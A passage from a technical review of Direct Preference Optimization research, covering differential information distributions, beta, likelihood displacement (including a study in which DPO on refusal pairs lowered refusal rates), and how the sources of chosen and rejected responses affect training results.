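| 1 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 54% |

With a beta of 0.1, which is within the usual range, the ideal rejected source is almost the same as the reference model. DPO multiplies the step from rejected to chosen by ten on a logarithmic scale, so the step in the data has to be small. C then beats A only slightly more often than chance, and that advantage exceeds two standard errors only after about 500 comparisons between the two. If a developer used the rejected source meant for a beta of 1 but trained with a beta of 0.1, the model would overshoot the target, and the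 ideal policy would write C 99.9% of the time.

The direction of the contrast matters as much as its size. Suppose A is the bad response, and a rejected source writes it 82% of the time, as the ideal one does at beta 1, but writes B 2% of the time and C 16%. DPO would then lead to a policy that writes B 90% of the time and C about 1%, because the rejected source writes C more often than the reference model does. A measure of average quality that rates B and C equally would score this source the same as the ideal one.

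### Why DPO's reward suits this data

DPO scores a response by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score from the RLHF objective, while Won and colleagues reach it by starting from the data.

If the preferences encode the differential information, the scores that fit them best are $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant. Preference training computes scores from the current policy using some formula, then adjusts the policy until the scores fit. For training to end at the target $\pi^*$, the formula must produce the best-fitting scores when the policy is $\pi^*$. The only formula that does this for every possible target is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Won and colleagues call DPO's log-ratio reward uniquely optimal in this sense.

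Only the reward is unique, not the DPO loss as a whole. Kim and colleagues generalise the loss while still identifying the target policy by its probability ratios, and their version can reach the same target. The result also depends heavily on its assumption about the data. If the data instead reflected the target's own probabilities, so that $y$ beat $y'$ with odds $(\pi^*(y)/\pi^*(y'))^\beta$, the same argument would single out $\beta \log \pi$, which leaves out the reference model. The theorem establishes which reward matches each kind of data, but which kind developers have is an empirical question.

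Won and colleagues first tested the theorem in a setting where they could satisfy its premise exactly. They gave a small model 32 possible responses and drew the reference model's logits (its unnormalised log-probabilities) from a normal distribution. They divided these logits by a temperature to get the target model's logits. A temperature of 4, for example, gives a much flatter distribution than the reference. To make preference pairs, they drew the chosen responses from the reference model and the rejected responses from the distribution given by the formula with beta set to 1.

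When they fitted a policy to these pairs using plain log-probability as the reward, it converged to the DID, as the theory predicts. They measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions, which fell towards zero. They then compared DPO with four other methods on the same pairs:

- SLiC, which asks for a minimum margin between the log-probabilities of the two responses
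- ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen response with a comparison of odds and needs no reference model
- SimPO, which compares average log-probability per token, also without a reference model
- Cal-DPO, which adds a term to DPO that fixes the scale of its rewards

For each of these, they searched over settings and kept the one that came closest to the target at any point in training. DPO still came closest at every temperature they report.

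The experiment confirms the algebra and shows that ordinary optimisation can find the solution. It's weak evidence that DPO is the better method in general, because the researchers built the data so that DPO's solution was the correct one, and most of the other methods have a different solution. The targets were also all flattened or sharpened copies of the reference model, so they raised or lowered a response's probability based only on how common it already was.

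### Policies ordered by log-margin

The power law is a demanding condition, and Won and colleagues try to show that it follows from something more familiar. A policy's *log-margin* on a pair of responses is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Several preference methods, including SLiC and SimPO, train the policy to widen this margin. A better policy presumably has wider margins than a worse one.

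In the worked example, the log-margin of C over A is −3.58 for the rejected source, −1.79 for the reference model and 0 for the target. The two increases are equal because beta is 1. In general, the power law requires that, on every pair, the increase from the rejected source to the reference model is exactly beta times the increase from the reference model to the target.

The May 2025 version states that the power law is equivalent to a looser ordering, in which the reference model's margin is "sufficiently larger" than the rejected source's if and only if the target's is sufficiently larger than the reference model's. The power law does imply this ordering, because under it, margins that grow at one step also grow at the other. The converse doesn't hold up. Its proof relies on the fact that when margins grow a great deal, the chosen response wins almost every time under either set of scores.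 The two sets then predict nearly the same win rates, but this doesn't establish the proof's conclusion that the scores themselves are nearly the same.

But very different scores can predict nearly the same win rates. Suppose that in the step from the rejected source to the reference model, B's margin over A grows by 10 and C's margin over A grows by 30. In the step from the reference model to the target, these margins grow by 20 and 30. Every margin, including C's over B, grows by at least 10 in each step, so the predicted win rates are all above 99.99%. The power law would need a beta of 0.5 to match B's margins and a beta of 1 to match C's, so no single beta fits both.

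An appendix relaxes the theorem by multiplying the margins by scaling factors, but it relies on the same approximation. Won and colleagues infer from the theorem that methods that widen log-margins implicitly assume the power law. This doesn't follow, because a method can widen every margin without keeping the increases in proportion. The October revision lists a refined discussion of log-margins among its changes, and its abstract uses a power law to explain how probabilities change during DPO training. The gap in the proof doesn't affect the formula for rejected responses, because that formula takes the power law as an assumption.

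### Whether real preferences encode the change or the target

We can read a win rate as describing either the target policy itself or its change from the reference model. In the earlier example, annotators prefer the polite reply to the professor by 3 to 1, and the reference model writes it only 5% of the time. Under the first reading, with beta at 1, the target writes the polite reply 75% of the time. Under the second, it does so about 14% of the time, as before.

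Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, model preference data as carrying information about the target language model itself, which is close to the first reading. Standard DPO follows the second reading.

Won and colleagues tested the two readings in their May version by training Mistral 7B with each of the matching rewards, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta \log \pi$. They used UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses, and set $\beta$ to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. A separate reward model with 27 billion parameters scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 test prompts. At each of five passes through the data, the researchers took each reward's best average score across the four values of $\beta$.

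The log-ratio reward produced higher scores on both datasets. Won and colleagues conclude that such datasets are better understood as encoding differential information than as encoding the target policy.

The evidence is indirect, because the experiment scores the results with a reward model and does not compare the win rates in the data with those that a known target would imply. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that with a limited set of pairs, keeping the reference model could produce higher scores whatever the preferences encode. The ideal policy under the log-ratio reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor learned from the comparisons, so it inherits that model's grammar, knowledge and habits of answering. The ideal policy under plain log-probability depends only on the comparisons, which would have to supply everything that makes a response coherent.

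If a dataset's win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model, one can always multiply the reference model by the exponentiated scores, raised to the power $1/\beta$, and call the result the target. The data then encode the differential information for reaching the target by definition, so the claim that they do is informative only if the target is identified in some other way. In this experiment the reward model identifies it, so the finding is that one of two formulas produces policies that this reward model scores higher. An annotator comparing two emails doesn't know how often the reference model writes either of them, so it is hard to see how the labels alone could favour one reading.

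The two rewards are also only two points on a scale. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* gives the reference model its own weight, gamma, which standard DPO sets equal to beta. Setting gamma to zero removes the reference model and leaves plain log-probability. Cho separates the two weights because a reference model can rank responses sensibly but be far too confident. In the email example, squaring the reference model's odds leaves the curt reply more likely than the polite one, but it lowers DPO's ideal share of polite replies from 14% to under 1%. Halving gamma exactly cancels the squaring. A value of gamma between zero and beta might have beaten both rewards that Won and colleagues compared.

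### What it would take to use the formula

To build pairs from the formula, a developer would first need chosen responses that come from the reference model. Won and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before preference training. Fine-tuning brings the two distributions closer but doesn't make them equal, and a small beta amplifies the remaining difference. Suppose the chosen responses are 59% A, 30% B and 11% C, one percentage point away from the reference model on A and C, while the rejected responses follow exactly the right distribution. The ideal policy then produces C 32% of the time with beta at 1, and 54% of the time with beta at 0.1, instead of the target 30%.

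Common ways of collecting data depart much further from the assumption. For one of their other datasets, Won and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The chosen responses therefore come from a selected part of what the larger model writes. The chosen and rejected responses also aren't independent draws, and the scorer always ranks any two responses the same way, so their order never reverses. The theory needs reversals because DPO uses their frequency to determine how far to move the model.

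The theorems also assume enough data to cover all possible responses and a policy that can assign any probability to each one. In real language models, responses share parameters, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2026) report that DPO can then reverse preferences or leave the model worse than it was before training, depending on how the comparisons are distributed.

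The formula also requires the target model's probabilities, but a developer who could sample from the target could simply train on its responses. Won and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest approximating the target, for example by refining it in stages with a strong teacher model. They regard the formula mainly as a conceptual guide.

The requirement is lighter if the developer has a reward $r$ and wants the policy that RLHF would produce from it. That target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting it into the formula cancels beta and gives

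$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-r(y)}$$

The ideal source of rejected responses is then the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards low-reward responses. A developer could approximate it by sampling from the reference model and keeping low-scoring responses more often than high-scoring ones.

In pairs built this way, $y$ beats $y'$ with odds of $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$, the same odds that a Bradley-Terry judge with scores $r$ would produce when labelling the two responses. A developer who has such a judge can therefore sample pairs from any source that connects all the responses, have the judge label them, and reach the same ideal policy without designing a source of rejected responses.

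## How the spread of differential information affects behaviour

Won and colleagues also use the DID to predict how training changes a model's behaviour. If the DID is narrow, with most of its weight on a few responses, they expect training to make the model more confident in what it already tends to write. If it is wide, they expect the model to spread its probability over more responses. They suggest this explains why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training, and why open-ended requests and factual questions benefit from different kinds of training.

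### Narrow and wide DIDs

Their measure of spread is the entropy of the DID:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y) \log q(y)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one response has all the probability and highest when all responses are equally likely (1.10 nats for three responses). The reference model in the earlier example, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90 nats.

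Won and colleagues claim that the DID has lower entropy than the reference model when training concentrates probability on the reference model's common responses, and higher entropy when training spreads probability out. They assume that training changes the model only moderately, and that responses the reference model almost never writes have almost no weight in the DID. The second assumption matters because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. If training doesn't change a string's probability, the ratio of its trained probability to its reference probability is 1, so without the assumption gibberish would have most of the weight in the DID.

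Here are three possible DIDs for the same reference model. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the DID and rescaling gives the target policy.

| | DID for A, B, C | Entropy of the DID | Target policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating on A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Spreading out | 0.22, 0.26, 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Moving to C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.22, 0.11, 0.67 |

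The spreading DID lowers A's probability from 0.60 to 0.50. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, as Won and colleagues assume, A is the chosen response in 60% of the pairs. With beta at 1, the distribution of rejected responses that leads to this target gives A a probability of 67%, so A loses probability even though it is chosen more often than B or C. A fall in the probability of chosen responses during preference training is called *likelihood displacement*. On this account, it results from the data, not from a fault in the training.

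The concentrating and spreading DIDs both fit the claim, but the DID that moves the model to C doesn't. It has the same entropy as the concentrating one, because entropy doesn't depend on which response has which probability. Yet A's probability falls to 0.22, so a narrow DID can cause more displacement than a wide one.

Small changes are also a problem for the claim. If training sharpens the reference model slightly, to 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, all three ratios stay close to 1. The DID is then nearly even, with an entropy of 1.08, but the claim requires an entropy below 0.90. Won and colleagues describe the link between entropy and behaviour as qualitative and say it needs a formal treatment.

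Their explanation of displacement has another weakness, because a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses is only weak evidence that the policy has spread out. When chosen responses come from the reference model, any change to the policy lowers this average, because the reference model gives its own responses a higher average log-probability than any other distribution does. In the table, the average falls from −0.90 to −0.94 when probability spreads out and to −1.58 when it concentrates on A. Real chosen responses come only roughly from the reference model, so the fall isn't guaranteed in practice.

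### Estimates on real datasets

Won and colleagues expect instruction-following data to have a wide DID, because annotators reward many different things, including style, helpfulness and safety. To check, they reused their Mistral 7B models trained with plain log-probability as the reward, which in theory converge to the DID that standard DPO would learn. They sampled four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and averaged the negative log-probabilities to estimate the entropy in nats.

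| | UltraFeedback | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated DID, beta 0.2 | 696 | 882 |
| Estimated DID, beta 0.1 | 620 | 694 |
| Estimated DID, beta 0.05 | 611 | 731 |
| Estimated DID, beta 0.02 | 464 | 710 |
| Reference model | about 374 | about 418 |

As predicted, every estimate is above the reference model's entropy, and the log-probability of the chosen responses fell throughout standard DPO training on the same datasets.

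The estimates are hard to interpret, though, because they don't separate length from variety. They are totals for whole responses, so a model that is equally certain about each token but writes responses 50% longer has 50% higher entropy. The Magpie-Pro column also conflicts with the theory, in which lowering beta raises a fixed distribution to a higher power. That always reduces entropy unless the distribution is uniform, but the estimate rises from 694 to 731 as beta falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

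### DPO against a sharpening variant

To test whether entropy affects what a model is good at, Won and colleagues wanted a method that learns from the same pairs but raises the probability of chosen responses. They tried two existing variants of DPO, but one didn't widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses as well as DPO does, and the other was unstable. They then designed their own method, DPO-PG ("projected gradient").

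At each step, DPO-PG computes the parameter change that would make the chosen responses more likely. If that change would also make the rejected responses more likely, DPO-PG removes the part of the change that does so. With small enough steps, this makes the chosen responses more likely without making the rejected ones more likely. The method doesn't use beta or a reference model.

They trained Mistral 7B with both methods on Magpie-Pro and on Magpie-G27, the dataset described earlier that pairs the best of five responses with the worst. They then evaluated the models on two tests of general instruction-following, Arena-Hard and WildBench, both scored by an AI judge. Arena-Hard gives a win rate as a percentage, and WildBench gives a rating like those used for chess players.

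| | Magpie-Pro: DID entropy | Arena-Hard | WildBench | Magpie-G27: DID entropy | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.2 | 426 | 18.5 | 1,146 | 463 | 30.0 | 1,145 |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 236 | 23.4 | 1,147 | 434 | 27.7 | 1,145 |
| DPO, beta 0.05 | 376 | 22.4 | 1,145 | 421 | 27.0 | 1,149 |
| DPO, beta 0.02 | 334 | 20.1 | 1,142 | 651 | 25.4 | 1,137 |
| DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6 | 1,130 | 324 | 24.0 | 1,130 |

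DPO generally did better than DPO-PG. The exception was the smaller model on Magpie-Pro, where DPO-PG scored 19.6 on Arena-Hard and DPO with a beta of 0.2 scored 18.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was clearer with the larger Gemma 2 9B. On Magpie-Pro, its Arena-Hard win rate was 24.9% with DPO-PG and between 33.8% and 36.7% with DPO. DPO-PG also had the lowest WildBench rating for both models on both datasets, although its confidence intervals overlap with DPO's.

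On eight question-answering benchmarks, covering subjects such as school science, arithmetic and common sense, the order reversed and DPO-PG did better. Won and colleagues report mean reciprocal rank, which reflects the order of the results but not the gaps between them. They conclude that general instruction-following depends on learning high-entropy differential information, and factual question answering on learning low-entropy differential information. The abstract of their revised paper, *Differential Information Distribution*, repeats this conclusion.

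The experiment can't establish that, because it changed the algorithm and not the data. When the two parameter changes don't conflict, DPO-PG imitates the chosen responses, as supervised fine-tuning does. Unlike DPO-PG, DPO also makes smaller updates on a pair once the model ranks it correctly. Any of these differences could explain why one method suits chat and the other suits factual questions. In three of the four cases, DPO-PG's best checkpoint came after the last of five passes through the data, so longer training might have improved it.

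Entropy does not predict results among the DPO runs, where the algorithm stays the same, although it should if entropy were what mattered. On Magpie-G27, the run with by far the highest DID entropy, 651, has the lowest Arena-Hard score of the four.

The DID entropy estimates are unstable. On Magpie-Pro, the earlier estimates for four DPO betas ranged from 694 to 882. In the later estimates for the same betas, three of the four runs fall below the reference model's 418, which makes their entropy low by the definition above. The two sets should agree if DPO converged, but the methods differ. For the later estimates, Won and colleagues paired one response per prompt from the trained model (chosen) with one from the reference model (rejected) and fitted another model to the pairs. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, whereas the theory calls for random samples.

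They flag the value of 236 as a probable outlier and test whether the fitted model had learned the differential information distribution (DID). If it had, it should give more probability to responses whose probability DPO had raised more. This held for 28.1% of prompts, while chance would give about half. For another run, DPO on Magpie-G27 with beta at 0.02, it held for 80.4%.

### Similarity as another cause of displacement

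The DPO loss depends only on the odds between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely. For example, if the probability of the chosen response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of the rejected response falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the odds rise from 4:1 to 20:1 and the loss falls. The remaining responses gain 0.29 in total, and the pair doesn't determine how that probability is divided among them.

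*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces displacement to this property. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. The argument concerns a single pair whose order never reverses, but this is usual for long responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for where the probability goes in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained small models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answers were single words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40. This shift towards the opposite answer didn't last, and by step 25 nearly all the probability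 had moved to "no" written with a small letter or a leading space.

The theory starts from how a model computes next-token probabilities. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on a preference pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever those two token vectors have in common cancels out.

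In a made-up example, token vectors have two components, negation and emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and of "Never" by 1.75, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The example ignores the changes that training also makes to the token vectors.

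For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they summed the model's hidden embeddings over each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits separating two responses didn't predict displacement.

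All of these groups came from one dataset with the same labelling criteria, so complex criteria alone can't be the cause of displacement. The entropy account could still be right, because each group has its own DID, but it doesn't explain why the DID should be wider when the two responses are similar. The explanations also apply to different situations. Won and colleagues describe the policy that ideal training would reach, where comparing two responses leaves the odds among all others unchanged. Razin and colleagues describe a real network, where shared parameters move those odds too.

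### Refusals compared with refusals

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to equally good responses, which Razin and colleagues think often happens in general instruction-following. To look for harm, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests, a task where good and bad responses are easy to tell apart.

The experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two small models from 2024 that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant responses. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

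After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Every label was consistent with the aim of refusing, but each pair compared two refusals and so contained no information about compliance. Probability moved from the refusals to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of compliant responses also lowered the refusal rate.

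Keeping only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than the filter did. A separate dataset, which paired a refusal with a compliant response from a variety of models, caused no displacement either. Razin and colleagues trained on it with a fifth of the learning rate, however, so the data may not be the only reason.

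The risk is greatest when the model being trained writes both responses in a pair and is already good at the task, because most pairs then contrast two versions of the same behaviour.

### Later work on displacement

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined one DPO step on one preference pair. The step raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, but barely changed that of unrelated responses. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement. The spillover is also consistent with the view that updates spread through shared representations.

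Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, question whether developers should discard difficult pairs, in which the two responses have similar ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller differences performed worse. But the difficult pairs helped when used for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. Their method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO to the easy pairs first and then fine-tunes on the chosen responses of the difficult ones (7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback). It beat standard DPO on three benchmarks scored by AI judges.

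The gap in ratings measures difficulty by how close two answers are in quality, whereas the CHES score measures how similar the model's internal representations of them are. Two equally good answers can have almost nothing in common, so the finding that small rating gaps hurt DPO doesn't show that displacement is the reason.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways. It also connects displacement to earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability that shifts away from a correct response will probably go to an incorrect one. The same reasoning could explain DPO-PG's advantage on factual questions without reference to the entropy of the DID.

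*ECHO* (2026) treats a fall in the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses as routine and not harmful in itself, and distinguishes it from a later failure in which the model's vocabulary collapses. Developers therefore can't tell whether anything is wrong just from a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability. They have to sample from the model to see what has become more likely.

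### Annotation criteria and entropy

Won and colleagues expect the labelling criteria to determine the entropy of the differential information distribution (DID). Ranking responses by factual correctness should give a narrow DID, and ranking them by overall quality should give a wide one. They didn't test this and leave the effect of annotation protocols to future work.

The prediction isn't obvious even in theory. If annotators care only about whether an answer is correct, all of the vast number of correct answers gain by the same factor, however long or oddly worded they are. Also requiring answers to be brief and polite would rule most of them out and narrow the DID. A broad set of criteria would widen the DID if any one good quality were enough to win a comparison, but not if a response needed all of them.

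A direct test would be to have annotators label the same pairs twice, once for correctness and once for overall quality, and then train a separate copy of the same model on each set of labels with the same algorithm. Any difference in entropy or ability would come from the labels.

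## Where the compared responses come from

Stronger models write better responses for comparison but cost more to run, and a developer working on the strongest model has no better one to write them. It therefore matters whether chosen responses have to be good or only better than the rejected ones. Two research groups reached different conclusions about this in 2025, although both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers.

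### Varying one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and sorted the responses to each prompt into five tiers from best to worst. They then ran DPO with beta at 0.1 on different combinations of tiers. The results differed most clearly on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The starting model's win rate there was 12.7%.

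| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Average gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen tier moved the result by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the rejected tier. Pairs of best and high responses gave better results than pairs of high and worst responses, even though the first kind has the smallest gap in the table and the second has a gap more than twice as large. A smaller experiment with 4,603 Open Assistant prompts showed the same pattern.

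Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% with the gap held at about 3.5, and from 21.3% to 28.4% with it held at about 1.4. When only the rejected responses changed, widening the gap raised the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

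They also state that scores on every benchmark rise as the chosen responses improve, which isn't quite true. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four UltraFeedback scores were 79.3, 78.6, 79.5 and 80.4. Most of the evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters comes from AlpacaEval.

Rejected responses can still matter despite these results. Cho and colleagues calculate that the DPO loss becomes more sensitive to a rejected response's probability as that probability falls, so rejected responses can come to dominate training. Pan and colleagues also varied only how highly a reward model rated the rejected responses, and that rating doesn't determine the direction of the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

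### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model. If they are right, some pairs help even though the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would make the model worse.

In one simple experiment, the number of bold headings in a response stood in for its quality. Before this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two instead raised the average to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged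 at 6.1.

The model learned that more headings are better, and the pairs didn't show how many are too many. Learning a preference without an upper limit is encouraging if the preference is for accuracy, but many qualities are good only in moderation.

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining responses and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

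| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO are modest, but fine-tuning on the same chosen responses cost the larger model nearly eight points.

They also trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, so the chosen responses came from the reference model, much as Won and colleagues assume. The average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the preference. A 0.4-point change is weak evidence alone, but the drop after reversal suggests that the order within each pair mattered.

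### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input is a random vector, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls on. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane represents the correct rule. A model is another vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two. A model 36 degrees away from $\theta^*$ is 80% accurate, and one 90 degrees away is no better than chance.

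Two teachers label each input. The student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label to the weaker teacher's, and when the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. Averaged over inputs, each update moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the stronger teacher and $\theta_r$ the weaker one. The stronger teacher points more nearly towards $\theta^*$, so subtracting the weaker one always leaves a component in the correct direction, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Writing $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$, the student starts to improve if

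$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap of the student's errors with the difference in the teachers' errors})$$

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so they usually overlap little. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and two teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

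The improvement may be tiny, though. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. If training continues, the teachers' errors accumulate and the student's accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher, so the theorem specifies when to stop. It also relies on the errors being unrelated, but language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes. The proof explains how training on weak pairs can improve a model, but it doesn't explain gains as large as those in the next experiment.

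### The Tülu 3 comparison

The recipe for Tülu 3 starts with about 271,000 prompts. Several models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, respond to them, and GPT-4o rates the responses. Each preference pair consists of the highest-rated response, marked as chosen, and a lower-rated one, marked as rejected. Geng and colleagues estimate that the ratings alone cost about $10,000.

They kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced everything else. One small model generated all the chosen responses, the next smaller model in the same family generated all the rejected ones, and no judge evaluated either. With a 3B model generating the chosen responses, producing these constructed pairs took about 6% of the original computation.

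| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 12.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 57.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 | several models |

Training on the best dataset that ranked responses by model size worked as well as training on the original preference data. Its rankings matched GPT-4o's for 80.5% of pairs, and replacing them with GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average score, 62.9. The method also matched the original data when used to train another model, OLMo-2-7B, averaging 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the original.

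To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses needs to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. They measured the gap with GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale. Results improved until the gap reached about 0.55 and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped, but added little once they were roughly as good as the responses of the model being trained. The 1.5B model falls well short of that level, and when its responses were the chosen ones, the gains were smaller than expected from the gap.

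The two datasets that paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. During training, the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

### Where the two findings agree

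Both groups find that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses eventually stops helping. Changing the rejected tier may have done so little in Pan and colleagues' experiments because all their gaps were already beyond the point where Geng and colleagues' results levelled off, though the two groups measured the gap on different scales.

The two studies disagree about whether the chosen responses limit how well the trained model can perform. Pan and colleagues say they do, but in the other study, a model trained on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B scores 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores 17.8. Pan and colleagues' best result is almost the same, at 36.5, although the two experiments used different prompts and settings.

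Whether there is a ceiling depends on beta and on where the rejected responses come from. With a fixed set of pairs and a small beta, the ideal policy overshoots the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues also study a different arrangement, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the policy generates new rejected responses throughout training. With a small beta, the loss gives all pairs about the same weight, so the average push away from the rejected responses depends on

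$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The pushes on individual responses cancel, leaving mainly imitation of the chosen responses and a weak pull towards the reference model. In the experiment, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. The rejected responses improve along with the policy, so the difference between chosen and rejected responses disappears as the policy approaches the source of the chosen ones. This leaves almost no signal for further improvement, so in this arrangement the quality of the chosen responses does limit how good the policy can become.

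However, beta can't explain the 81 headings. The ratio formula covers only responses in the data, none of which had more than three headings. The model extended the pattern to responses it had never seen in training, and that extension depends on how a neural network generalises.

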